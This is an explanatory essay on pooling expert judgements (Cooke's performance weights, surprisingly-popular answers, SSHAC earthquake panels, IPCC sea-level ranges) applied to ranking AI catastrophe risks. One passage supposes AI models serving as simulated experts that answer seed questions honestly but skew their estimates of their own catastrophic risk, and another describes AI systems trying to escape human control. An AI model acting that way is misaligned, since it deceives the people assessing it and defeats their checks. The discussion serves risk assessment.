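Seed questions usually ask for a quantity. A panel on food-borne illness, for example, had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. Each expert gives three numbers, chosen so that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance below the middle one, and a 95% chance below the highest. Her numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

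*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, the organisers count how many true values fell in each interval. If there are N seed questions and s1 to s4 are the shares of true values in the four intervals, the mismatch is

r = 2N × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)],

where an empty interval adds nothing. The expert's calibration score is a p-value, the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were exactly right would show a mismatch of at least r by bad luck. (Organisers get it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A score near zero means that luck is a poor excuse.

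An expert could protect her calibration by giving very wide intervals that tell nobody anything, so the method also scores how concentrated her answers are. For each question, the analyst marks out a range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, plus a margin. If her four intervals take up shares q1 to q4 of that range, her information score for the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/q1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/q2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/q3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/q4).

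An expert scores zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the range, and her score rises as she puts her numbers closer together. The score doesn't depend on whether she was right. The organisers average it over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get zero weight. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. They then use the resulting weights in a linear pool for the questions they care about.

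### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose Maria and Tom answer ten seed questions, each with a range of 0 to 100. Maria always answers 25, 50 and 75, and Tom always answers 45, 50 and 55.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% point | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% point and the median | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95% point | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95% point | 0 | 2 |
| Mismatch r | 1.5 | 10.6 |
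| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.251 | 0.025 |
| Weight | 91% | 9% |

Tom's 90% intervals missed five of the ten true values, while Maria's missed one, as expected. If hers had contained all ten, her calibration score would have been slightly lower, at 0.55. Tom is nearly five times as informative as Maria, but her calibration score is 49 times his, so she gets ten times the weight. Any calibration cut-off above 0.014 would exclude Tom and give Maria all the weight.

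Calibration scores within a panel can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold. Information scores therefore mostly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke and Goossens compared the method with equal weights in 45 panels, in which 521 experts had assessed subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and falls from ladders. They scored each combined forecast by multiplying its calibration by its information. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted forecast beat both the equally weighted one and the best single expert. In another 15, the method gave one expert all the weight, so its forecast was the same as that expert's. Equal weights came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

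This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up, and that it would "cast a long shadow" over the method if differences between experts did not persist beyond the seed questions.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this problem and tried a harder test. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 panels he examined. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a fifth of the time.

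Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to the method. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, and the pool gives heads 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, so the pool gives the missing tail only 32%. Likewise, it gives a missing head only 32%. Over ten tosses, the test makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is.

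The objection is sound, but the coin example also shows how much a single question can change the weights. An organiser with ten seed questions should worry about that whichever test she prefers.

Later tests held back several questions at once.

| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 14 panels | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 13 panels | Half, then the other half | 20 of 26 |
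| Colson and Cooke, 33 panels | About 20%, in every possible combination | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 49 panels | About 20%, in every possible combination | 42 of 49 |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins in 49 would be about one in five million. The last two rows overlap because Cooke and colleagues added newer panels to Colson and Cooke's. Still, performance weighting seems to beat equal weighting on the measure performance weighting uses, and on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

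Performance weights won often, but by a modest margin. In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, they typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on the questions held back. In a panel with ten seed questions, only two were held back at a time. Performance weights did worse than equal weights in some panels, and in one they did worse however the analysts divided the questions.

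The advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower forecasts. In the 49 panels, performance-weighted forecasts were much more informative than equally weighted ones, though their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Colson and Cooke consider this difference small, which is fair when individual experts' calibration scores differ by factors of thousands. For a reservoir engineer who needs a usable range, the narrower forecast is well worth the lower calibration. Someone worried about catastrophe has more reason to hesitate, because the narrower forecast may exclude the extreme outcomes she is asking about.

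Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's best guess was from the truth. Averaging the experts' middle numbers typically missed by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as much as the equally weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for a range and pooling the whole distributions, which needs no seed questions. Weighting the experts by performance reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. On the *Salmonella* question, the average of 48 experts' middle numbers was 533, while both pools came close to the true value of 200.

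### Skill, luck and what the score rewards

To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, creating imaginary experts with a random mixture of everyone's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each panel. If no expert is consistently better than the others, a real panel should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce that result in only two or three panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels.

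So some experts are better at seed questions, but this doesn't settle how well a short test can identify them. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe thought ten seed questions too few. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, as Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered, in the title of *There is Data, and then there is Data*, that only experimental evidence will settle whether weighting is useful.

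The public data cover many fields, and performance weighting's 42 wins in 49 panels are hard to dismiss on the grounds that each panel was small. But the panels were paid studies for clients, not experiments designed to compare methods, and most of the analysis comes from Cooke and his co-authors. Williams and colleagues independently compared methods using a panel advising on a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. Performance weights and equal weights both beat the individual experts. The best results came from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their estimates and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude. Because this was only one panel, it is weak evidence that discussion works better than weighting.

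Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly. Cooke answers that they do over a long series of questions, because the method scores the whole set together. He prefers this to scoring each forecast separately, and gives the example of two imaginary weather forecasters. Over 1,000 days, each gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it never rains on the days she gave a chance below 50% and always rains on the others. A score that adds up the accuracy of each forecast favours the second forecaster. Cooke considers this a fault, because her probabilities are far from how often it actually rained.

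A weather forecaster can give the wrong probabilities and still separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly. Her forecasts would be useful to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. Ranking risks requires much the same skill, but under Cooke's calibration score, an expert who had it would get almost no weight if her percentages were off.

### What happens to X

X comes first whenever the alarmed experts together hold more than about 6.4% of the weight, the same threshold as for the minister's confidence in them. Tom's 9% would be enough if he were alarmed and Maria dismissive. Because the experts' weight matters rather than their number, a single alarmed expert can put X first if she scores well, but nine can fail to if the tenth expert has nearly all the weight.

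Cooke's method often leaves only a few experts with any influence. Suppose two members of the example panel each get half the weight, and that skill on the seed questions is unrelated to views about X. The two could be any of 45 possible pairs.

| The two experts left | Number of pairs | Probability of X | X's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarmed | 3 | 30% | 1st |
| One from each group | 21 | 15.05% | 1st |
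| Both dismissive | 21 | 0.1% | 5th |

X has a 53% chance of coming first and a 47% chance of coming last. Its probability averaged over all 45 pairs is still 9.07%, but the organisers will see the result from only one pair. That is appropriate if the seed questions show who understands X, because two good experts should then outweigh seven mistaken ones. Otherwise, the method has replaced the average of ten opinions with the opinions of two experts chosen by chance.

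The choice of seed questions can affect who receives weight as much as the choice of experts does. Cooke and colleagues give an example from a 2018 panel on ice sheets, apparently the one whose forecasts of sea-level rise Bamber and colleagues published in 2019. The panel had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The analysts recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Twelve experts never received any weight. Seven of the other eight received all of the weight under some sets and none under others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights it produces for one panel.

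The swings would hardly matter on a question where those eight experts roughly agreed. But if some had been alarmed about X and the others dismissive, leaving out three questions about ice could have moved X from the top of the list to the bottom.

A common variant of the method may also work against X. Under *item weights*, an expert's influence on each question depends partly on how informative her answer is, so she can reduce her influence by giving a wide range when she knows little. Applied to the probability of a single event, this rule would reward answers close to zero or 100%. Measured against a 50% chance, an answer of 0.1% is about eight times as informative as one of 30%. If all ten experts were equally well calibrated, the three alarmed ones would together get only 5% of the weight, just because the dismissive experts sounded more certain, and X would fall to 1.6%, behind A.

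### What a dozen questions can test

Even a perfect score on the seed questions is little evidence that an expert can judge very small probabilities. With 12 questions, about one true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals. Twelve questions are enough to expose someone like Tom, but they can't show whether an expert is right to give something a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the method never requires her to state such a number.

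Organisers could instead ask about yes-or-no events. Cooke and Goossens describe a version in which experts sort events into probability bins, but the bins typically run from 10% to 90%, so neither 0.1% nor A's 2% would fit. Adding bins for lower probabilities wouldn't help much with so few questions. Suppose an expert gives each of 12 unrelated events a 0.1% chance, and none happens. The chance of that was 98.8% if she was right, and 88.6% if the true probability of each event was 1%, ten times her figure. The result is only 1.1 times as likely under her figure as under the higher one. It would take about 300 such events, all failing to happen, for that ratio to reach 15.

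The same 12 questions would be a much stricter test of the alarmed experts. If they gave each event a 30% chance and none happened, the odds against that result would be about 70 to 1 by their own forecasts. An organiser would learn that 30% was too high for those 12 events, but almost nothing about whether 0.1% was too low, so she could not conclude that the dismissive experts were right.

### Writing seed questions about AI

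The method works best if the seed questions closely resemble the real ones. Barons and Aspinall (2019), in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, wanted forecasts of food prices after Britain left the European Union, so they used seed questions about past changes in food prices. Recruiting the panel still took a lot of work. They sent three rounds of invitations to a three-day workshop, 191 in all, and had to fill most of the ten places with academic colleagues and volunteers.

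Sometimes the seed questions have to come from a neighbouring subject. Researchers can't poison people to measure how toxic a substance is, but Cooke and Goossens note that experts can be tested on its effects in other species. They think a problem suits expert judgement only if relevant measurements of this kind exist. General-knowledge questions are not an adequate substitute, since studies have found that performance on them does not predict performance in an expert's own field.

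For a catastrophe caused by AI, the closest measurements are hard to identify. An organiser could ask what score the best system will reach on a test next year, or how many accidents a public database will record. Forecasting tournaments on AI have used questions that can be answered about as soon. Someone who follows the field closely would do well on these. But the experts on the example panel might agree on all of them and still disagree about X, because they disagree about what a very capable system would do. If skill at almanac questions doesn't carry over to an expert's own subject, skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes either.

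Cooke and Goossens say that if organisers can't find suitable seed questions, they should give up on this kind of scientific consensus. They can instead survey the range of views in the field, or give equal weight to each group with a stake in the outcome. By its developers' own standards, then, the method may be unsuitable for a panel on loss of control.

AI risk modelling faces the same obstacle. Jackson and colleagues report that the 22 participants in their 2026 workshop on the subject considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Engineers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. Without outcomes to compare it with, a model can't be shown to be accurate, but waiting for those outcomes would defeat its purpose.

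The participants still saw a place for expert judgement, though they found it expensive, slow and open to bias. They thought good estimates need people who know both a field such as biosecurity and the current state of AI, and that few people do. Skilled generalist forecasters might replace some of these experts, but the participants doubted this would work for highly technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues add that organisers often turn to experts because tests of AI systems don't measure what a risk model needs. They want better tests as well as better surveys, since relying heavily on experts only moves the uncertainty into the experts' judgement.

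Workshop participants also discussed using AI language models as simulated experts. These are cheap and always available, and an organiser can give them thousands of seed questions. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested weights in Cooke's style, though with a different score, on a panel of seven language models of mixed quality. On a hard multiple-choice test, weighting limited the effect of the weaker models, raising the panel's accuracy from 83.8% with equal weights to 87.8%, but the panel still did no better than its best model, which scored 88.0% on its own.

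Those questions had answers, but for estimates of catastrophic risk, Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI models would be circular, because the systems under assessment would help to assess themselves. More capable models might recognise this and skew their estimates. Seed questions would be a weak safeguard, because a model could answer them all honestly and skew only its estimate of the catastrophic risk.

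### Finding an informed minority without seed questions

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, a method that needs no record of past accuracy. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The answer chosen is the one that turns out more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, so the majority is wrong. Those who say yes expect 80% of people to agree with them. Those who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg but also that many people get this wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 76.5% for yes and 23.5% for no. Since 35% said no, more than predicted, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method picks it. This works because the informed minority anticipates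 the majority's mistake, which the majority doesn't know it is making.

An organiser could ask the example panel whether X is more likely than A to cause a catastrophe. Three experts say yes. Suppose these three expect 50% of the panel to say yes, while the other seven expect only 10% to. The average prediction is then 22%. The actual figure is higher, at 30%, so X ranks above A. If the seven had expected 30% to say yes, the average prediction would have been 36% and A would have ranked above X. X's rank would therefore depend on how well the dismissive experts knew their colleagues' opinions.

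This makes the method poorly suited to a Delphi study. Once the experts have seen the panel's first answers, they know that about 30% are alarmed, so neither answer can surprise them much. Published surveys of AI researchers may have a similar effect on a panel that has never met.

A minority can also be larger than people predicted without being well informed. Imagine that 5% of people hold a false belief and expect 10% to share it, while everyone else expects 2%. The average prediction is 2.4%, so the false belief is "surprisingly popular" and is chosen as the answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy avoid this in their theory by assuming that people broadly agree on how the evidence would look if each answer were true, and differ only in which evidence they have seen. Two camps with different ideas about how AI will develop may not meet that condition.

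An organiser can't tell from the survey answers alone whether she has found people who know about Harrisburg or people who share a delusion. Prelec, Seung and McCoy therefore tested their method on questions with known answers, where they could count how often the surprisingly popular answer was correct.

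## The case for reporting the full spread of judgements

For subjects without suitable seed questions, Cooke and Goossens suggest that organisers could survey the range of views in the field instead. Other analysts would do this for most subjects. One is Morgan, a professor of engineering and public policy who has interviewed experts on subjects from climate change to the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on his paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, he says it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgements than to combine them. He warns that if experts use very different models of how the world works, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view.

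For example, the linear pool gives 9.07% for X, a figure that nobody on the panel believes and nobody could argue for. The alarmed experts think the true figure is more than three times as high, and the dismissive experts think it is about ninety times lower.

A defender of averaging can reply that 9.07% is meant to be the right figure for a minister who trusts all ten experts equally, not any one person's view. But she may not trust them equally once she has heard their reasons. If she gives the alarmed experts a 5% chance of being right, she should put X at about 1.6%, below A. She can't make that adjustment if the organisers tell her only the average.

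The average also depends on whom the organisers invite. Morgan wants a panel to include all the major perspectives in the field, not to be a representative sample as in an opinion poll. On a panel chosen that way, the number of experts in each camp means very little. The average for X would be 15% with five experts from each camp and 3% with one alarmed expert and nine dismissive ones, though the range of views would be the same.

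### Estimates that belong together

Morgan is firmest about experts' answers that will go into a non-linear model, such as one that multiplies its inputs. He says organisers should definitely not combine those answers before putting them into the model. Suppose two experts split loss of control into two steps: an AI system tries to escape human control, and the attempt succeeds. One expert gives the first step 90% and the second 10%, because she expects many attempts by systems too weak to succeed. The other gives the first step 10% and the second 90%, because he expects very capable systems that rarely try. Both put the overall chance at 9%.

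If the organisers average each step and then multiply, they get 50% × 50%, or 25%. The two experts agree on the overall probability, and 25% is almost three times their figure. The error comes from combining the frequent attempts one expert expects with the capable systems the other expects. Bates's estimate of AI risk drew an answer at random for each of six steps, so it could be wrong in the same way if respondents' answers to different steps were related.

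The example doesn't count against every method of combining judgements, because averaging the two experts' final answers would have done no harm. A linear pool also loses less information when experts estimate a quantity. Suppose three experts expect the sea to rise by 2 metres and seven expect 0.3 metres. The pooled distribution gives a 30% chance of 2 metres and a 70% chance of 0.3 metres, so an engineer can see both possibilities. If she looks only at the mean, 0.81 metres, she may build a sea wall that is too low for a 2-metre rise and higher than needed for a 0.3-metre one. For an event that either happens or doesn't, like X, the pool is a single probability, which doesn't show that the panel was split.

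### The contents of an uncombined report

A report without a combined answer gives each expert's estimate, the reasons for it, and what would follow if each camp were right. Collecting all this through interviews takes more work than sending out a questionnaire. Morgan illustrates such an interview with the example of a colleague estimating how long it takes to drive to the airport. The colleague first gives a maximum of 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend not to move far enough from it.

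Morgan usually brings a younger researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Some experts say they had forgotten that work and change their answer. More often, they know the work but distrust it, perhaps because they doubt how the other group calibrated its instruments. Readers who learn these reasons can see what the experts disagree about, which they couldn't learn from the numbers.

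Breaking a risk into steps can also help to locate a disagreement. Suppose all ten experts on the example panel give very capable AI systems a 50% chance of arriving within the period. The alarmed experts give such systems a 60% chance of causing catastrophe X if they arrive, and the dismissive experts give them 0.2%. Multiplying the two steps gives the original 30% and 0.1%. The experts disagree only about the second step, so better forecasts of when the systems will arrive would not settle the dispute. According to Jackson and colleagues, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of this approach for catastrophic failures of a complex engineered system. They warn that the method assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor.

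The estimates have to be numbers, because people mean different things by words such as "likely". Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000 between members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". All ten experts on the example panel could honestly call X "unlikely", so a report that used only that word would present them as unanimous despite their sharp disagreement.

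Organisers should also let experts decline to answer. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could report very low confidence but had no option to answer "I don't know". If asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, an expert without that option might enter 0.1% and be mistaken for someone confident that the risk is low.

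For the final part of the report, the organisers work out the consequences separately for each camp. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, recommends doing this when experts' differences may reflect separate schools of thought. The result for the minister who can eliminate one risk, with a million lives at stake in each, is as follows.

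| | If the alarmed experts are right | If the dismissive experts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 30% | 0.1% |
| X's place | 1st | 5th |
| Expected deaths prevented by eliminating X | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented by eliminating A | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss from eliminating the wrong one | 280,000 | 19,000 |

Wrongly choosing A would cause about 15 times as many deaths on average as wrongly choosing X, so she needs only about 6.4% confidence in the alarmed experts to choose X. The organisers can tell her this without taking a side.

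### Two earthquake studies

The most expensive lesson in how to present divided expert judgements probably comes from assessing earthquake risk at US nuclear plants. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reassess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. A major one had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and geologists could no longer rule out another elsewhere on the coast. Too few large eastern earthquakes had been recorded to settle the question, so two groups asked experts.

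Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes both studies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the regulator, asked 11 experts where earthquakes would occur and how often. Another five experts provided models of how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance from an earthquake. The laboratory combined the judgements of each expert in the first group with the models of each expert in the second. The Electric Power Research Institute, working for the utilities, used six teams of geoscientists and its own method.

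The National Research Council (1997) reports that the two studies broadly agreed on the sites' relative hazard, but that their absolute estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. Livermore's figures were consistently higher, according to the National Academies. Either study could have been used to list the most dangerous sites. But an engineer designing a plant needs to know how much shaking to expect, and a ranking doesn't include that information.

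One person, the fifth ground-motion expert, had a large influence on the gap. The US Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992) compares the two studies' median estimates for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. At the typical site, Livermore's median was 1.67 times the utilities' figure. Without that expert, the ratio was 1.06. On rock, where shaking is easier to predict than on soil, the ratio fell from 1.75 to 1.02.

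The mean estimates were further apart, because a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. In the 1989 results, Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its distribution. Someone who saw only the mean couldn't have known that most of the distribution was lower, or that one expert's model mattered so much. Leaving that expert out would have brought the studies closer together without showing that he was wrong.

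In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again and found a problem with the original questions. The number of earthquakes N of at least magnitude m roughly follows

log N = a − bm,

where b is the rate at which earthquakes become rarer as they get stronger. The first study had used questionnaires that asked for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. Small errors in b become very large errors at high magnitudes. If a is fixed and b is uncertain by 0.2, N is uncertain by a factor of about 6 at magnitude 4, but about 25 at magnitude 7. The new interviewers showed the experts the historical record and asked them directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes.

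The experts' preferred earthquake rates hardly changed, but their uncertainties shrank a lot. The smaller uncertainties and new ground-motion estimates together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 at a ground acceleration of one-fifth of gravity. Much of the original spread had therefore come from the questionnaire. This is a problem for publishing every answer as given, because a full report of the first study would have presented the effects of a bad question as expert opinion.

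The revised estimates still covered a wide range. The table gives Sobel's figures for the Arkansas plant as chances in a million per year that the ground would shake harder than the level shown.

| Level of shaking | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of gravity | 1.4 | 16.5 | 114 | 73 |
| About the force of gravity | 0.003 | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The 85th percentile is about 80 times the 15th for the weaker shaking and about 800 times for the stronger. For the stronger shaking, the mean is also ten times the median. An engineer who receives the median and both percentiles along with the mean can see how little anyone knows about the rarest earthquakes, which the mean alone wouldn't show.

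### Agreeing on the shape of a disagreement

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee to find out why the studies had differed. The committee published its guidelines in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Its shorter account, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), concludes that such differences commonly come from the process rather than the science. Earlier studies had given experts too little time face to face, confused their roles, and fixed in advance the formula for combining their answers.

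Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things that a panel might agree on:

1. The same value or model.
2. The same probability distribution.
3. A combined distribution that represents the panel.
4. A combined distribution that represents the whole scientific community.

They aim for the fourth, which they think is potentially the easiest to reach. Experts who can't agree on how the ground will shake can often agree on how informed opinion is divided. If the example panel's split held across the whole field, all its members could sign a statement that about three experts in ten give X a 30% chance and the rest give it 0.1%, without changing their minds about X.

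Under the guidelines, panel members first give their own estimates and then describe the views of the whole field. A small team questions them, runs the discussions and takes responsibility for the final distribution. During discussions, the team may ask a member to explain a colleague's reasoning back to that colleague, even if they disagree with it.

The committee also considered how to treat an isolated extreme view. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this opinion a fifth of the total. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the panel, including that expert, who else in the field holds the view. If nobody else out of a hundred does, the team can give it a weight of one in a hundred.

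A rule like this could decide where X ranks. Suppose only one member of the example panel is alarmed. With equal weights, X's mean is 3.09% and X ranks first. If the team finds that only one in a hundred experts in the field is alarmed, the mean falls to 0.4% and X ranks last. The team therefore has to decide who counts as part of the field. The Delphi study left that choice to the experts, who rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise.

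Budnitz and colleagues call an unusual view an outlier only if the expert can't support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. That seems fair when one person holds the view. But when two camps have different assumptions about AI, the larger camp may find the smaller camp's reasoning weak because of those assumptions.

Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, reviewed a decade of practice and pointed out another weakness in the guidelines, which provide no way to measure whether a study has captured the views of the informed community, or whether any study could. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), a study should instead represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", and independent reviewers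 must follow it from start to finish. A small camp with good arguments may do better under this wording, since the test is whether its position is defensible, not how many people hold it.

Analysts have used the process in at least six countries, and US plant operators used it to reassess their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima disaster. It only partly supports Morgan's position, because the committee wanted the whole range of opinion combined into one final distribution, with equal weights for the experts where possible.

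### Sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report

Another way to handle disagreement is to leave out what experts can't agree on. Critics accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, of doing this in 2007. The summary of its fourth report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100.

RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, explains how the IPCC built up that range. For the warmest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warmer water and 12 cm from glaciers. The IPCC subtracted 3 cm for the ice sheets, assuming that Antarctica would gain more ice than Greenland lost, which left 37 cm. Some ice had begun to flow faster into the sea, which appeared to have raised sea level by up to 0.7 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2003. Nobody could model this properly, so the IPCC assumed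 that the contribution would stay constant, which adds at most about 7 cm over a century.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the contribution started at 0.7 mm a year and doubled every 20 years, it alone would add about 63 cm over a century, more than the top of the IPCC's range of 18 to 59 cm. This is an illustration and not a forecast, but a reader couldn't tell from the range that it excluded such a possibility.

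Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement fixed policymakers' attention on the expected outcome when they also needed to understand the extremes. According to the extract in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, the IPCC's new range for sea-level rise was narrower than its previous one and had a lower top, even though recent observations had shown how poor the ice-sheet models were. The previous summary had also estimated how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might add after 2100, but the new one didn't mention that ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the scientists had left it out because they couldn't agree. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reproduces the abstract of a later study by Jessica O'Reilly,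 Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer, which examined how the earlier consensus on the ice sheet broke down between the two reports.

Oppenheimer and colleagues mention other options the IPCC had, including expert elicitation, which Bamber and colleagues later used for ice sheets, and reports by smaller, perhaps competing, teams. They compare the omission with the history of the ozone layer. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all models left them out. Official assessments played down this gap until scientists announced in 1985 that they had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, which those reactions turned out to explain.

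Some scientists rejected the criticism in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), which called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The summary did acknowledge that the ice sheets might contribute more. Hansen (2007), however, thought that scientists were often too cautious about ice sheets, and that their caution could "lock in future disasters". The critics may be wrong about the IPCC's motives but right about the effect of printing a precise range beside a vague warning.

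The IPCC published a range, so a range alone doesn't meet the critics' objection. The range of 18 to 59 cm covered differences between models and scenarios, but not the possibility that all the models lacked something important. On the example panel, if the organisers dropped X because the experts couldn't agree on it, the published estimates for the other four risks would show no disagreement and look very reliable.

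Even a complete set of expert answers may be too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, in which people's ranges missed the truth far too often. Physicists also stated too little uncertainty about the speed of light, and for more than two decades the range around the recommended value didn't include the best value known today. If both camps on the example panel have overlooked something about AI, showing all ten estimates won't reveal it.

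### Who combines the answers in the end

The most practical objection to reporting the spread is that officials still have to choose. A minister who reads both camps' estimates and eliminates A is acting as if the alarmed experts were very probably wrong. She may not realise she has made this judgement, or an adviser may have made it for her when he cut the report to one page. If the report doesn't combine the experts' answers, somebody may do so privately, without a formula that others can check.

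Organisers can largely meet this objection by publishing the spread with one or more combined figures and explaining how they calculated each. They can also state the level of trust at which the decision changes. Someone should be responsible for the choice of weights, as the committee's integrating team is in an earthquake study. This takes more work and exposes the organisers to criticism, as any honest method would.

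Readers might also pick the expert whose view they prefer. *Structured expert judgment* (2015), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, observes that any expert's view will suit some interested parties and harm others. In the earthquake dispute, the utilities had paid for the study with the lower hazards. If the Livermore report had given only 55 separate results, one for each pair of experts, a plant owner could have quoted the lowest and an opponent of nuclear power the highest.

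Combining the answers doesn't remove this temptation, because people can choose the formula instead. On the example panel, the mean puts X at the top and the median puts it at the bottom, so someone who wants either result can ask for the formula that produces it and still sound neutral. Such a choice is harder to hide if the ten original answers are on the same page.

Readers can also miss a risk in a long report. Oppenheimer and colleagues accept that the IPCC's full chapters described the limits of the models, but complain that the caveats became cryptic or disappeared in the summaries, which had far more influence. If a panel published a distribution from each of 100 experts for each of 24 risks, its report would contain 2,400 distributions, and few ministers would read much of it.

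The organisers therefore also have to choose how to summarise the spread. This is easy for the example panel, where one sentence can describe both camps. If the answers had been spread evenly between 0.1% and 30%, the organisers would have had to decide whether there were two camps, three or none. They could avoid that decision by showing every answer as a dot on a line, which takes up very little space.

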